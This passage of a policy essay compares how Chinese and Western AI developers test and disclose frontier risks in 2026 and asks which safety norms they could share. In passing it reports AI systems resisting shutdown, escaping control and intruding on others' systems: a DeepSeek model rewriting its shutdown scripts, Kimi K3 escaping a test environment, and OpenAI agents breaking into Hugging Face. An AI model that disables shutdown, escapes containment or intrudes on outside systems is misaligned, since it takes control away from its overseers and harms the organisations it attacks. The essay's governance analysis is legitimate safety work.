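| Beliefs about the hazard | Developers who fear a hazard test for it early, even without legal or commercial pressure |

More than one explanation can be true, and different ones may apply to testing and to publication.

### Binding rules

Chinese law explains most of the content testing in China and why developers send the results to the regulator instead of the public. It could also explain why they run few tests for biological weapons or resistance to shutdown, since no binding Chinese rule requires such tests.

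Rules explain less of what happened in 2026, when Chinese developers took several steps that no Chinese law required. In August, Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 for safety checks. In October, Moonshot reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking capabilities. Tencent and DeepSeek then brought in outside evaluators, and DeepSeek published its policy on 3 December.

The companies may have been preparing for future law. Shen reported in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (July 2026) that policy analysts thought a regulatory shift might be imminent as Chinese models caught up. Thorbecke adds that officials have since announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI. European law may also matter, because it applies to foreign developers that offer their models in the EU. Concordia AI, which the European AI Office had selected for a workshop on the qualifications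 of outside evaluators, used the EU's term "systemic risk" in the title of its DeepSeek assessment.

This version of the explanation is plausible but hard to disprove, since almost any voluntary measure could be preparation for some future law. It would be more convincing if companies' new tests closely followed a published draft.

### Distance from the frontier

A developer whose model is too weak to help a terrorist has less reason to test whether it would. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* described DeepSeek's V3.2 as unlikely to be capable enough to be dangerous, though it was unclear whether the company had tested it for safety.

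Zhipu's behaviour in August 2026 fits this explanation best, because the company became more careful at about the time its model approached the American ones in a dangerous skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 trailed only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol among the models Zhipu tested on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can develop exploits for real security flaws. Zhipu also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu released the weights only after vetted security partners had spent two weeks evaluating the model.

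Zhipu was still less cautious than its American competitors, even as its models became more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, whereas Zhipu's restriction was temporary. Axios also reports that Chinese laboratories were tuning their open models for cyber tasks while some American laboratories slowed their releases.

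DeepSeek does not fit this explanation well. V4 Pro was behind the strongest open-weight model in every area Concordia AI tested, yet DeepSeek commissioned the assessment and then published one of the most detailed release policies in China. If distance from the frontier were the only factor, DeepSeek should have waited. It may have been preparing for a stronger successor.

Being behind the frontier is also a weak excuse for not testing at all. A developer can't be sure that its model is below a dangerous threshold until it has measured the capability, and it can't recall weights after publishing them. Transformer gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that people discovered could produce child sexual abuse material after it had been released. Copies kept circulating after it was withdrawn. A first round of automated tests could also be quite cheap.

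### The cost of disclosure

In Chang and Hsiao's article, Sarah Sun, who heads the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, says American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish risk assessments partly to support their fundraising. She says Chinese companies avoid publicity about risks because regulators and investors may be less willing to accept a model that looks dangerous.

DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation fits this explanation, as do CAICT's anonymous results, since anonymity lets companies take part in tests without embarrassing themselves. Disclosure could do political as well as commercial harm. A company that announced that its model might escape control would be alerting the officials who decide whether its products can stay on the market.

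By November 2026, though, DeepSeek was willing to let Concordia AI publish a finding that its model rewrote shutdown scripts. Publication must have become less risky or more useful to the company. One likely reason is that the authorities had begun to discuss the problem openly, which lowered the political risk of reporting it. Two months earlier, TC260's safety framework had described models that disable their shutdown scripts. On 16 November, the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI with goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026).

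This does not prove that official statements caused the disclosure. DeepSeek must have commissioned the assessment before the *Qiushi* article appeared, since the tests would have taken time. The company may also want to reassure foreign customers or answer the criticism that followed CAISI's evaluation. But of the four explanations, what a company stands to lose by disclosing best explains why it would test privately one year and publish the next.

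### What Chinese scientists believe

Some Chinese experts are concerned about advanced AI. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the views of three prominent researchers. It notes that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting the Party in public, but also that most of the statements it quotes were made in Chinese for domestic audiences. Those statements are therefore unlikely to have been made to impress foreigners.

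Huang Tiejun chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. In 2015, he wrote hopefully about a "superbrain" that could surpass human intelligence and improve itself, though he was unsure whether it would be an angel or a devil. In 2021, he and six colleagues published a paper on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. He signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, and later argued that people should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear. Logogram points out that his academy nevertheless does little safety research.

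Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory believes that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. His laboratory has done much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. But several of its SafeWork projects deal with hallucinations, checking AI-written code and efficient computing, which are closer to reliability than to loss of control.

Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, a founder of AI research in China, has worried mostly about systems already in use. In 2022, he said that people had already lost control of AI while its intelligence was still rudimentary. He meant that neural networks are hard to understand and behave unpredictably. He then dismissed the danger of AI helping people make weapons, but he considered deepfake fraud a serious risk. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, a company that sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason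 to stress such problems.

All three scientists think AI is dangerous, but they disagree about which danger is near. Huang has consistently expected AGI around 2045, much later than the leaders of the main American laboratories. Someone who expects AGI in 20 years can sincerely fear it and still spend this year's budget on reducing hallucinations.

The scientists' views are also only indirect evidence of what companies believe, since Huang and Zhou run research institutes and Zhang is a professor. From public statements, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take the prospect of AGI seriously but not that of superintelligence, which would far surpass people. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". A developer who sees self-improvement as ordinary engineering will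 probably see less need for a red line. Even so, Thorbecke reports that Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie has said keeping the whole world safe will require international cooperation.

Official opinion is also mixed. In September 2026, the foreign ministry dismissed American appeals for a slowdown as "fearmongering" (Lee, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Two months later, *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival. The two positions are compatible, since *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and an official can fear a loss of control while suspecting that Americans want to use that fear to hold China back.

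### China's AI safety association

People with these concerns gained a formal platform in February 2025, when CnAISDA launched alongside the Paris AI summit. This network was behind the expanded pledge of that July. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) traces it to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned about AI in the late 2010s. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a computer scientist; and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. Many of its experts are at Tsinghua University, which is also its listed address.

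Singer and colleagues believe the experts are genuinely worried about catastrophes, but suspect the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a voice in international discussions. As of mid-2025, CnAISDA mainly represented China abroad and, unlike the British and American institutes, did not test models itself. This let China join talks on frontier AI without imposing new requirements on its developers.

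Some members of the association do run their own tests. According to Singer and colleagues, the topics range from harm to China's national image to advice on making dangerous chemicals. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes another Chinese effort outside the companies, Concordia AI's platform for tracking models from 15 developers in China and abroad. The platform covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

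The association's history suggests that belief alone did not change what companies did. Concerned experts had a national platform from early 2025, but most of the companies' visible measures came in the second half of 2026, when their models were more capable and the authorities had said more about loss of control. The experts may still have made those measures possible by developing the tests and vocabulary first. DeepSeek, for example, relied on Concordia AI for an evaluation and for much of its policy's framework.

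### The objection to Western standards

In The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*, Chinese industry insiders argue that their companies manage AI risks in their own way and should be judged in their cultural context, not through a Western lens.

Foreign reviews can be unfair to Chinese companies in what they leave out. A reviewer who looks only for a framework on catastrophic risks may give a company no credit for testing its models with thousands of questions on discrimination, privacy and forbidden content, even though some of that testing protects users. The reviewer may also assume that a company did no testing when it reported its results confidentially to a regulator.

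The argument that safety depends on cultural context is much weaker for catastrophic misuse and loss of control. A virus made with a model's help would be as deadly in Shanghai as in San Francisco, and culture doesn't change whether a shutdown script works. TC260, Zhou's laboratory and DeepSeek also treat these as real risks, so a foreigner who asks about them is not imposing a purely Western concern. Cultural context might still affect how a company should respond. For example, the company might report to a ministry instead of publishing a system card, but outsiders could not then verify the result.

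### Western motives

The four explanations should apply to Western developers too, and a simple contrast between two countries does not fit the evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), reviewers found a substantial gap between the three leading companies and a lower group made up of xAI, Meta, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The two American companies in the lower group had much the same weaknesses as the three Chinese ones, including gaps in what they disclosed about risk assessment.

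Binding rules can't explain that gap, because xAI and Meta operate under the same American laws as Anthropic. They also can't explain how the Western policies began, since the first ones were voluntary. Newer laws may now prevent companies from dropping the practice.

Distance from the frontier also explains only some of the differences among Western developers. The three leading companies also tend to have the strongest models, as this explanation predicts. But Anthropic wrote rules for catastrophic capabilities years before its models approached most of them, which suggests that beliefs about the risk mattered too. Its founders feared catastrophic AI, and many of its employees still do. Thorbecke reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI face pressure from staff who are said to worry that unreleased models are becoming too powerful to launch safely.

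Sun's point about fundraising gives some reason to be sceptical of this. A report that a new model is dangerously good at finding security flaws is a warning, but customers and investors can also read it as evidence that the model is very capable. A company that wanted only the publicity could therefore publish impressive capability tests and say little about its failures. Anthropic and OpenAI have also disclosed failures, including models that attacked outside systems, though an attack on another company might have been hard to keep secret. Human uplift trials measure how much a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task. The Future of Life Institute criticised Anthropic for leaving one out of its latest risk assessment, but a company can skip an expensive test even if it believes the hazard is real.

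Beliefs seem to explain better than any law why Western developers started testing early. Model capability and the shrinking downsides of disclosure best explain why Chinese developers tested and disclosed so much in late 2026, but the evidence for China covers only a few months and a handful of companies. A harder test of this explanation would arise if a Chinese model led the world in a dangerous skill. If its developer withheld the weights and published the reason, commercial caution alone would be a poor explanation.

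## What the difference means for industry norms across borders

An industry norm is a rule that companies follow because customers, competitors or governments expect them to, whether or not a law requires it. Developers in China and the West could share a norm if they wanted to prevent the same harm and if outsiders could tell who was following it.

### Shared hazards and national values

Some candidates meet these conditions much better than others.

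| Candidate norm | What it rests on | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Test whether a model can help make a biological weapon | Shared hazard | Good |
| Test whether a model resists shutdown or escapes its test environment | Shared hazard | Good |
| Test whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | Shared hazard, though governments also want the skill | Fair |
| Warn others about serious incidents | Shared hazard, if everyone means the same thing by "incident" | Fair |
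| Limit harmful manipulation | Borderline | Poor without a narrow definition |
| Restrict the publication of powerful weights | Borderline, because commercial interests differ | Poor |
| Forbid or protect particular political speech | National values | None |

Biological weapons are the easiest case for a shared norm, because an epidemic started with a model's help would soon cross borders, and no government could expect its own population to escape it.

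Shared norms on loss of control are nearly as easy to agree on, because escaped models have already caused trouble across borders. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu. More tightly restricted American models had been less useful for the job, according to The Straits Times. A month later, Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped a British test environment.

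Norms on cyberattacks are harder to agree on, since intelligence services in both countries also break into foreign computers. A government may want its own models to be good at hacking and foreign ones to be bad at it. It could still accept a norm on testing, which doesn't require anyone to give up the ability. Some companies may go further on their own. In ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

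Chinese and American standards for political content do not overlap. US government evaluators faulted DeepSeek's models for repeating Communist Party narratives, while a Chinese content tester could fail a model for contradicting them. No wording would satisfy both, so a joint norm has to leave out political content.

### Harmful manipulation

DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and the signatories of the EU's Code of Practice all assess the risk of harmful manipulation, so a joint norm might seem within reach. But the label can cover both mass deception by AI and speech that a government dislikes. Consider three imaginary cases:

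- A fraudster has an agent run 10,000 fake accounts that spread a false report of poisoned drinking water.
- A student asks a chatbot for an accurate account of the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown and posts it under her own name.
- A government runs 10,000 fake accounts that praise its policies.

Officials in both countries would probably call the fraudster's campaign manipulation. A Chinese regulator could also object to the student's post as a threat to social stability, while a Western developer would consider it ordinary speech. The government's campaign uses the same method as the fraudster's, but few governments would report their own campaigns.

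Defining manipulation by its message therefore won't work. Defining it by falsehood is not much better, because someone has to decide what is false, and China's rules for generative AI already forbid "fake and harmful information".

A definition based on method has a better chance. It could cover an operator who uses AI to pose as many independent people, or a model that exploits what it knows about someone's weaknesses to change their mind. The student does neither. The word "many" matters because a ban on all false identities would also cover a dissident who writes under a pseudonym.

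Developers could measure how persuasive a model is without using real political claims. For example, researchers could invent a town and claim that its bridge is unsafe. They could have 500 volunteers discuss the claim with a model that argues for it, and give another 500 a leaflet that does the same. If 45% of the first group and 25% of the second end up believing the claim, the model is 20 percentage points more persuasive than the leaflet. Laboratories in Beijing and San Francisco could run the same experiment without agreeing on which real opinions are acceptable. A first agreement could include this measurement and leave prohibitions to national law.

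### One norm, two ways to comply

Suppose that a Chinese and an American developer both adopt the norm "test for severe risks before release and publish the result".

The Chinese developer counts political unrest as a severe risk. It tests its new chatbot on 1,000 questions from its content bank, finds 96% of the answers acceptable and publishes the figure on launch day. The American developer tests whether its model can help a novice make a pathogen, and announces that the model is below the company's threshold. Both developers have kept their promise, but nobody can compare the two models using the published results.

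Naming the hazard in a shared norm would close only part of the gap. Suppose two companies test for biological weapons risk. One sends 100 dangerous requests to its filtered online service, which refuses 98 of them. The other trains out its model's refusals and finds that it answers 70 of 100 expert questions correctly. The same model could produce both results, because the first test measures the safeguards and the second measures what the model knows. Chinese and Western developers could each report whichever result looks better.

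More exact wording would remove most of these choices.

| Words in the norm | What a company could do | Wording that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| "Test" | Test only with the filters on | Test with and without filters, and after training out the refusals |
| "Severe risks" | Choose its own risks | Cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of control |
| "Before release" | Test the online service but not the weights it publishes later | Test before outsiders get access, and again before publishing weights |
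| "Publish" | Publish months afterwards | Publish by the day of release |
| "The result" | Report only that the model passed | Give the scores, the number of attempts and the score that would have stopped the release |

Companies could still use different tests, and a score of 60 on one may not mean the same as 60 on another. To address this, the governments and companies that signed the Paris Call of November 2026 agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). They also agreed to create a public repository, which could include red-teaming protocols and benchmarking tools. Publishing every test question would help attackers and let developers train their models on the answers, so some would have to stay secret, perhaps held by a third party.

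Open weights make it easy to check the tests themselves. Evaluators in Beijing and London could download the same model and measure the same skill. If one group scores it at 62 and the other at 41, the difference must come from their procedures, and they can fix it before they compare models that only one of them can use. Outsiders can also repeat a company's published tests on its open weights without asking permission. They can't do this with a closed model, so American developers would have to grant special access to make the checking mutual.

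Outside evaluators are the other way to close the gap. American companies could copy DeepSeek's arrangement with Concordia AI, under which DeepSeek could not veto the findings. The Straits Times reports that Chinese standards already let developers commission third-party safety assessments. Finding an evaluator that both sides trust would be harder. An American company would hesitate to show an unreleased model to a Beijing organisation, and a Chinese company would have similar doubts about an American government institute. An institute in a third country, such as Singapore, might suit both.

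### Existing venues and their missing members

None of the main venues has the leading Chinese and American developers as members.

| Venue | Who takes part | What it covers | Who is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Call, November 2026 | A group of governments and companies, including France, Canada, Anthropic and OpenAI | Common evaluations, incident reports, shutdown mechanisms | The American and Chinese governments, Google, Meta, xAI and all Chinese developers |
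| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six American companies | Internal controls, audits, board oversight | All foreign developers |
| Frontier Model Forum | Large American companies | Safety research and shared practices | Chinese developers |
| EU rules | Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | Chinese companies, from the first signatories of the voluntary Code |
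| US–China talks, September 2026 | The two governments | Dialogue and an incident channel | Developers and all other governments |

The Seoul commitments of 2024 come closest to an industry norm shared across borders. They have three Chinese signatories, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not joined by late 2025.

The Paris Call concentrates on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, the hazards that Chinese and Western developers are most likely to share. The Élysée published the text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), on 9 November. The Dutch version lists nine national leaders and nine companies. Anadolu Agency's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) relays a Canadian list that omits Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain but adds Sakana AI and four civil society organisations. The Call is still open to new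 signatories, so a Chinese company could join.

The Paris Call commits signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. If a Chinese developer signed, these would include China's content standard, so the company could count political filtering towards its compliance with the Call.

The White House Accord is also voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), its signatories accepted four layers of oversight, and the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A Chinese company could adopt the same audits and board committees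 without changing what it means by safety. Similarly, an auditor could certify that a company follows its procedures without checking whether those procedures cover biological weapons.

Amazon and Meta have since joined the four founders of the Frontier Model Forum, where members can compare methods before publishing them. Chinese developers usually have to wait for publication, which makes it harder for them to influence practices that others may later expect them to follow.

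The EU's AI Act can apply the same rules to Chinese and American developers. Open-source models are exempt from some of its duties, but not from those on systemic risk. However, a developer with paying customers in Europe has much more to lose from enforcement than one that only posts its weights online, and Europeans could keep using copies they had already downloaded. DeepSeek, at least, would already have a basis for complying, since its own list of risks is close to the Code's.

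### The US–China incident channel

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments that use different names for the technology. The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council wrote "AI". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) also used "AI", although the White House had said both leaders agreed to the new name.

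A more serious problem is that the White House did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Public statements also leave open who would staff the incident channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Before the summit, American officials proposed alerts for incidents considered national security threats. That wording would invite misunderstanding, because China's official idea of national security includes politics and the Party's hold on power. If a chatbot helped people organise a protest, Beijing might consider that an incident even if Washington did not. It would be safer to list specific events, such as a model leaving its test environment, entering another organisation's systems or disabling its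 own shutdown mechanism.

On 10 November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). When the two countries' leaders met again in Shenzhen nine days later, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026); EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had said in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". If Washington will exchange methods but not accept common rules, voluntary norms among companies become more important.

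### Agreement without a common definition

The case for common norms does not depend on a common meaning of safety. It can be set out in four steps:

1. A norm tells companies what to do.
2. Its drafters can describe that conduct without using the word "safety".
3. Companies can have different reasons for the same conduct.
4. Chinese and Western developers can therefore follow the same norm while disagreeing about what else safety includes.

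"Test whether the model disables its shutdown script" means much the same in Beijing and San Francisco, though a Chinese official may want the result because the Party fears anything it can't control, and an American engineer may want it because she fears for humanity. Rivals have made this kind of agreement before. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their warships should behave near each other at sea, which required only a common wish to avoid collisions. At the September summit, China and the United States also agreed to speed up work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

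This argument is convincing for tests and incident reports, but weaker for decisions about release. A company deciding whether to release a model has to weigh the model's dangers against its benefits, and the company's other beliefs affect that judgment. A developer who regards open weights as protection against American dominance may accept more risk than one who doesn't. Companies could therefore agree on what to measure long before they agree on how much danger should prevent a release.

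### Evasion, censorship and protectionism

Vague agreements can hide non-compliance. In the Paris Call, developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the phrase "as appropriate" appears later in the same sentence. A company that never admits an evaluator could say that evaluation was never appropriate. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the Call lacks teeth.

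This is a good objection to vague norms, but it doesn't apply to every shared norm. Outsiders could quite easily check a promise to run three named tests and publish the scores. Fewer companies will probably sign promises this precise, at least at first, but the public would learn more from four companies that publish comparable results than from twenty that promise to act appropriately.

Shared wording on AI safety could also lend legitimacy to censorship. If Western developers sign a general statement on "AI safety" with Chinese ones, Beijing can present its content rules as part of an international consensus. Drafters could reduce this danger by naming the hazards the norm covers and stating that it excludes political expression. A Chinese developer could accept such a clause without breaking Chinese law. It would still run its political tests for the regulator, but they would not count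 towards the norm. Some risk would remain, because taking part can improve a company's reputation whatever the text says.

Governments can also use safety as a pretext for shutting out competitors. In October 2026, the American government ordered federal agencies to ban DeepSeek, which angered Beijing, ChinaTechNews reported. There can be real security reasons to keep a foreign chatbot off government computers, but a ban also helps domestic suppliers. A norm against open weights would raise the same suspicion, because it would hurt Chinese developers the most. The Paris signatories took a more careful position, acknowledging both the danger of people removing a model's safeguards and the benefits of open weights for research and innovation.

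One way to tell whether a government is using safety as a pretext to exclude a foreign company's model is to check whether it applies the same test and pass mark to domestic companies' models. If it also publishes the results, the excluded company can dispute them.

### Content testing as a way to enforce other tests

Some researchers argued in 2025 that the Chinese government could require safety frameworks with tools it already has. Its content rules make this plausible. Regulators can already require companies to test chatbots for 31 risks before launch, so perhaps they can also require tests of whether a chatbot would help someone build biological weapons.

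Chinese officials could quite easily extend the existing legal process to severe risks by adding a section on them to the assessment that a public chatbot already needs for filing. They could justify the change by citing China's 2025 national emergency plan, which puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics.

Measuring the risks would be harder. A content reviewer needs a list of forbidden subjects and a few minutes for each answer, but a tester needs specialist knowledge and perhaps a laboratory to judge whether a model's advice would help someone grow a virus. Sheehan and Singer wrote in 2025 that China's evaluation system for frontier risks lagged behind the American one.

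The pass marks would also have to change, because a weapons test would have to score a model on its worst answer rather than its failure rate. A chatbot can answer 15 of the 300 questions it should refuse and still pass that part of the content assessment. If those 15 answers were working instructions for making 15 pathogens, the model would be extremely dangerous.

Filing would also miss models that a company uses only internally, and foreigners couldn't verify results that go only to the regulator.

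The claim is therefore right about enforcement but too optimistic about testing. The Chinese government could demand these tests and keep a public chatbot offline if its developer skipped them. But it would have to take much of the testing method from groups such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. It would also have to publish at least a summary of the results if it wanted foreign developers to trust them.

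### China's draft controls on hacking tools

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted. The draft is closer to a binding rule on a severe hazard. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives the breakdown as 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine.

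China's draft rules would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of tools that find software vulnerabilities. ChinaTechNews reports that the ministries cited possible attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that companies would have to register some exports in advance while the final list was pending.

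It makes sense to treat malicious code generators differently from tools that find vulnerabilities, because the generators mainly help attackers, while defenders also need to find vulnerabilities to repair them. A complete ban on exporting vulnerability-finding tools could hurt organisations like Hugging Face, which used a Chinese model to investigate a break-in.

However, the draft covers commercially valuable technologies as well as dangerous ones. The prohibited technologies also include AI models trained on Chinese "core data", according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Eyes Curbs On AI, Biotech, Solar Exports* (2026), and Global Times mentions designs for advanced AI chips. In China Daily's *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports* (2026), officials and experts said the changes would protect both national security and core technologies. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export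 Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) describes the revision as routine and not directed at any country. The hacking controls may be sincerely meant, but listing them with solar technology makes it easy for foreigners to suspect protectionism.

China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026), a less reliable source, reports that models with 2 trillion or more parameters could also face restrictions. If so, this part of the draft would be a poor safety rule, because a model's size does not determine how good it is at hacking.

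About a week after the draft appeared, Moonshot announced that it had reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills. The draft is unlikely to have caused the reduction, because Moonshot had to remove the cyber data before training the model, though the company may have known the draft was coming.

The draft's biggest practical difficulty is how to treat general-purpose models, such as Kimi, that are also good at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. If the ministries treat them as vulnerability-discovery tools, a developer might need permission to publish weights that foreigners can download. If they don't, the controls will miss some of the best tools available. To apply the controls based on danger instead of size, the ministries would need a test of hacking ability and a score above which the controls apply. That would give Chinese regulators a binding reason to measure a dangerous capability,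 which the content standard has not done.
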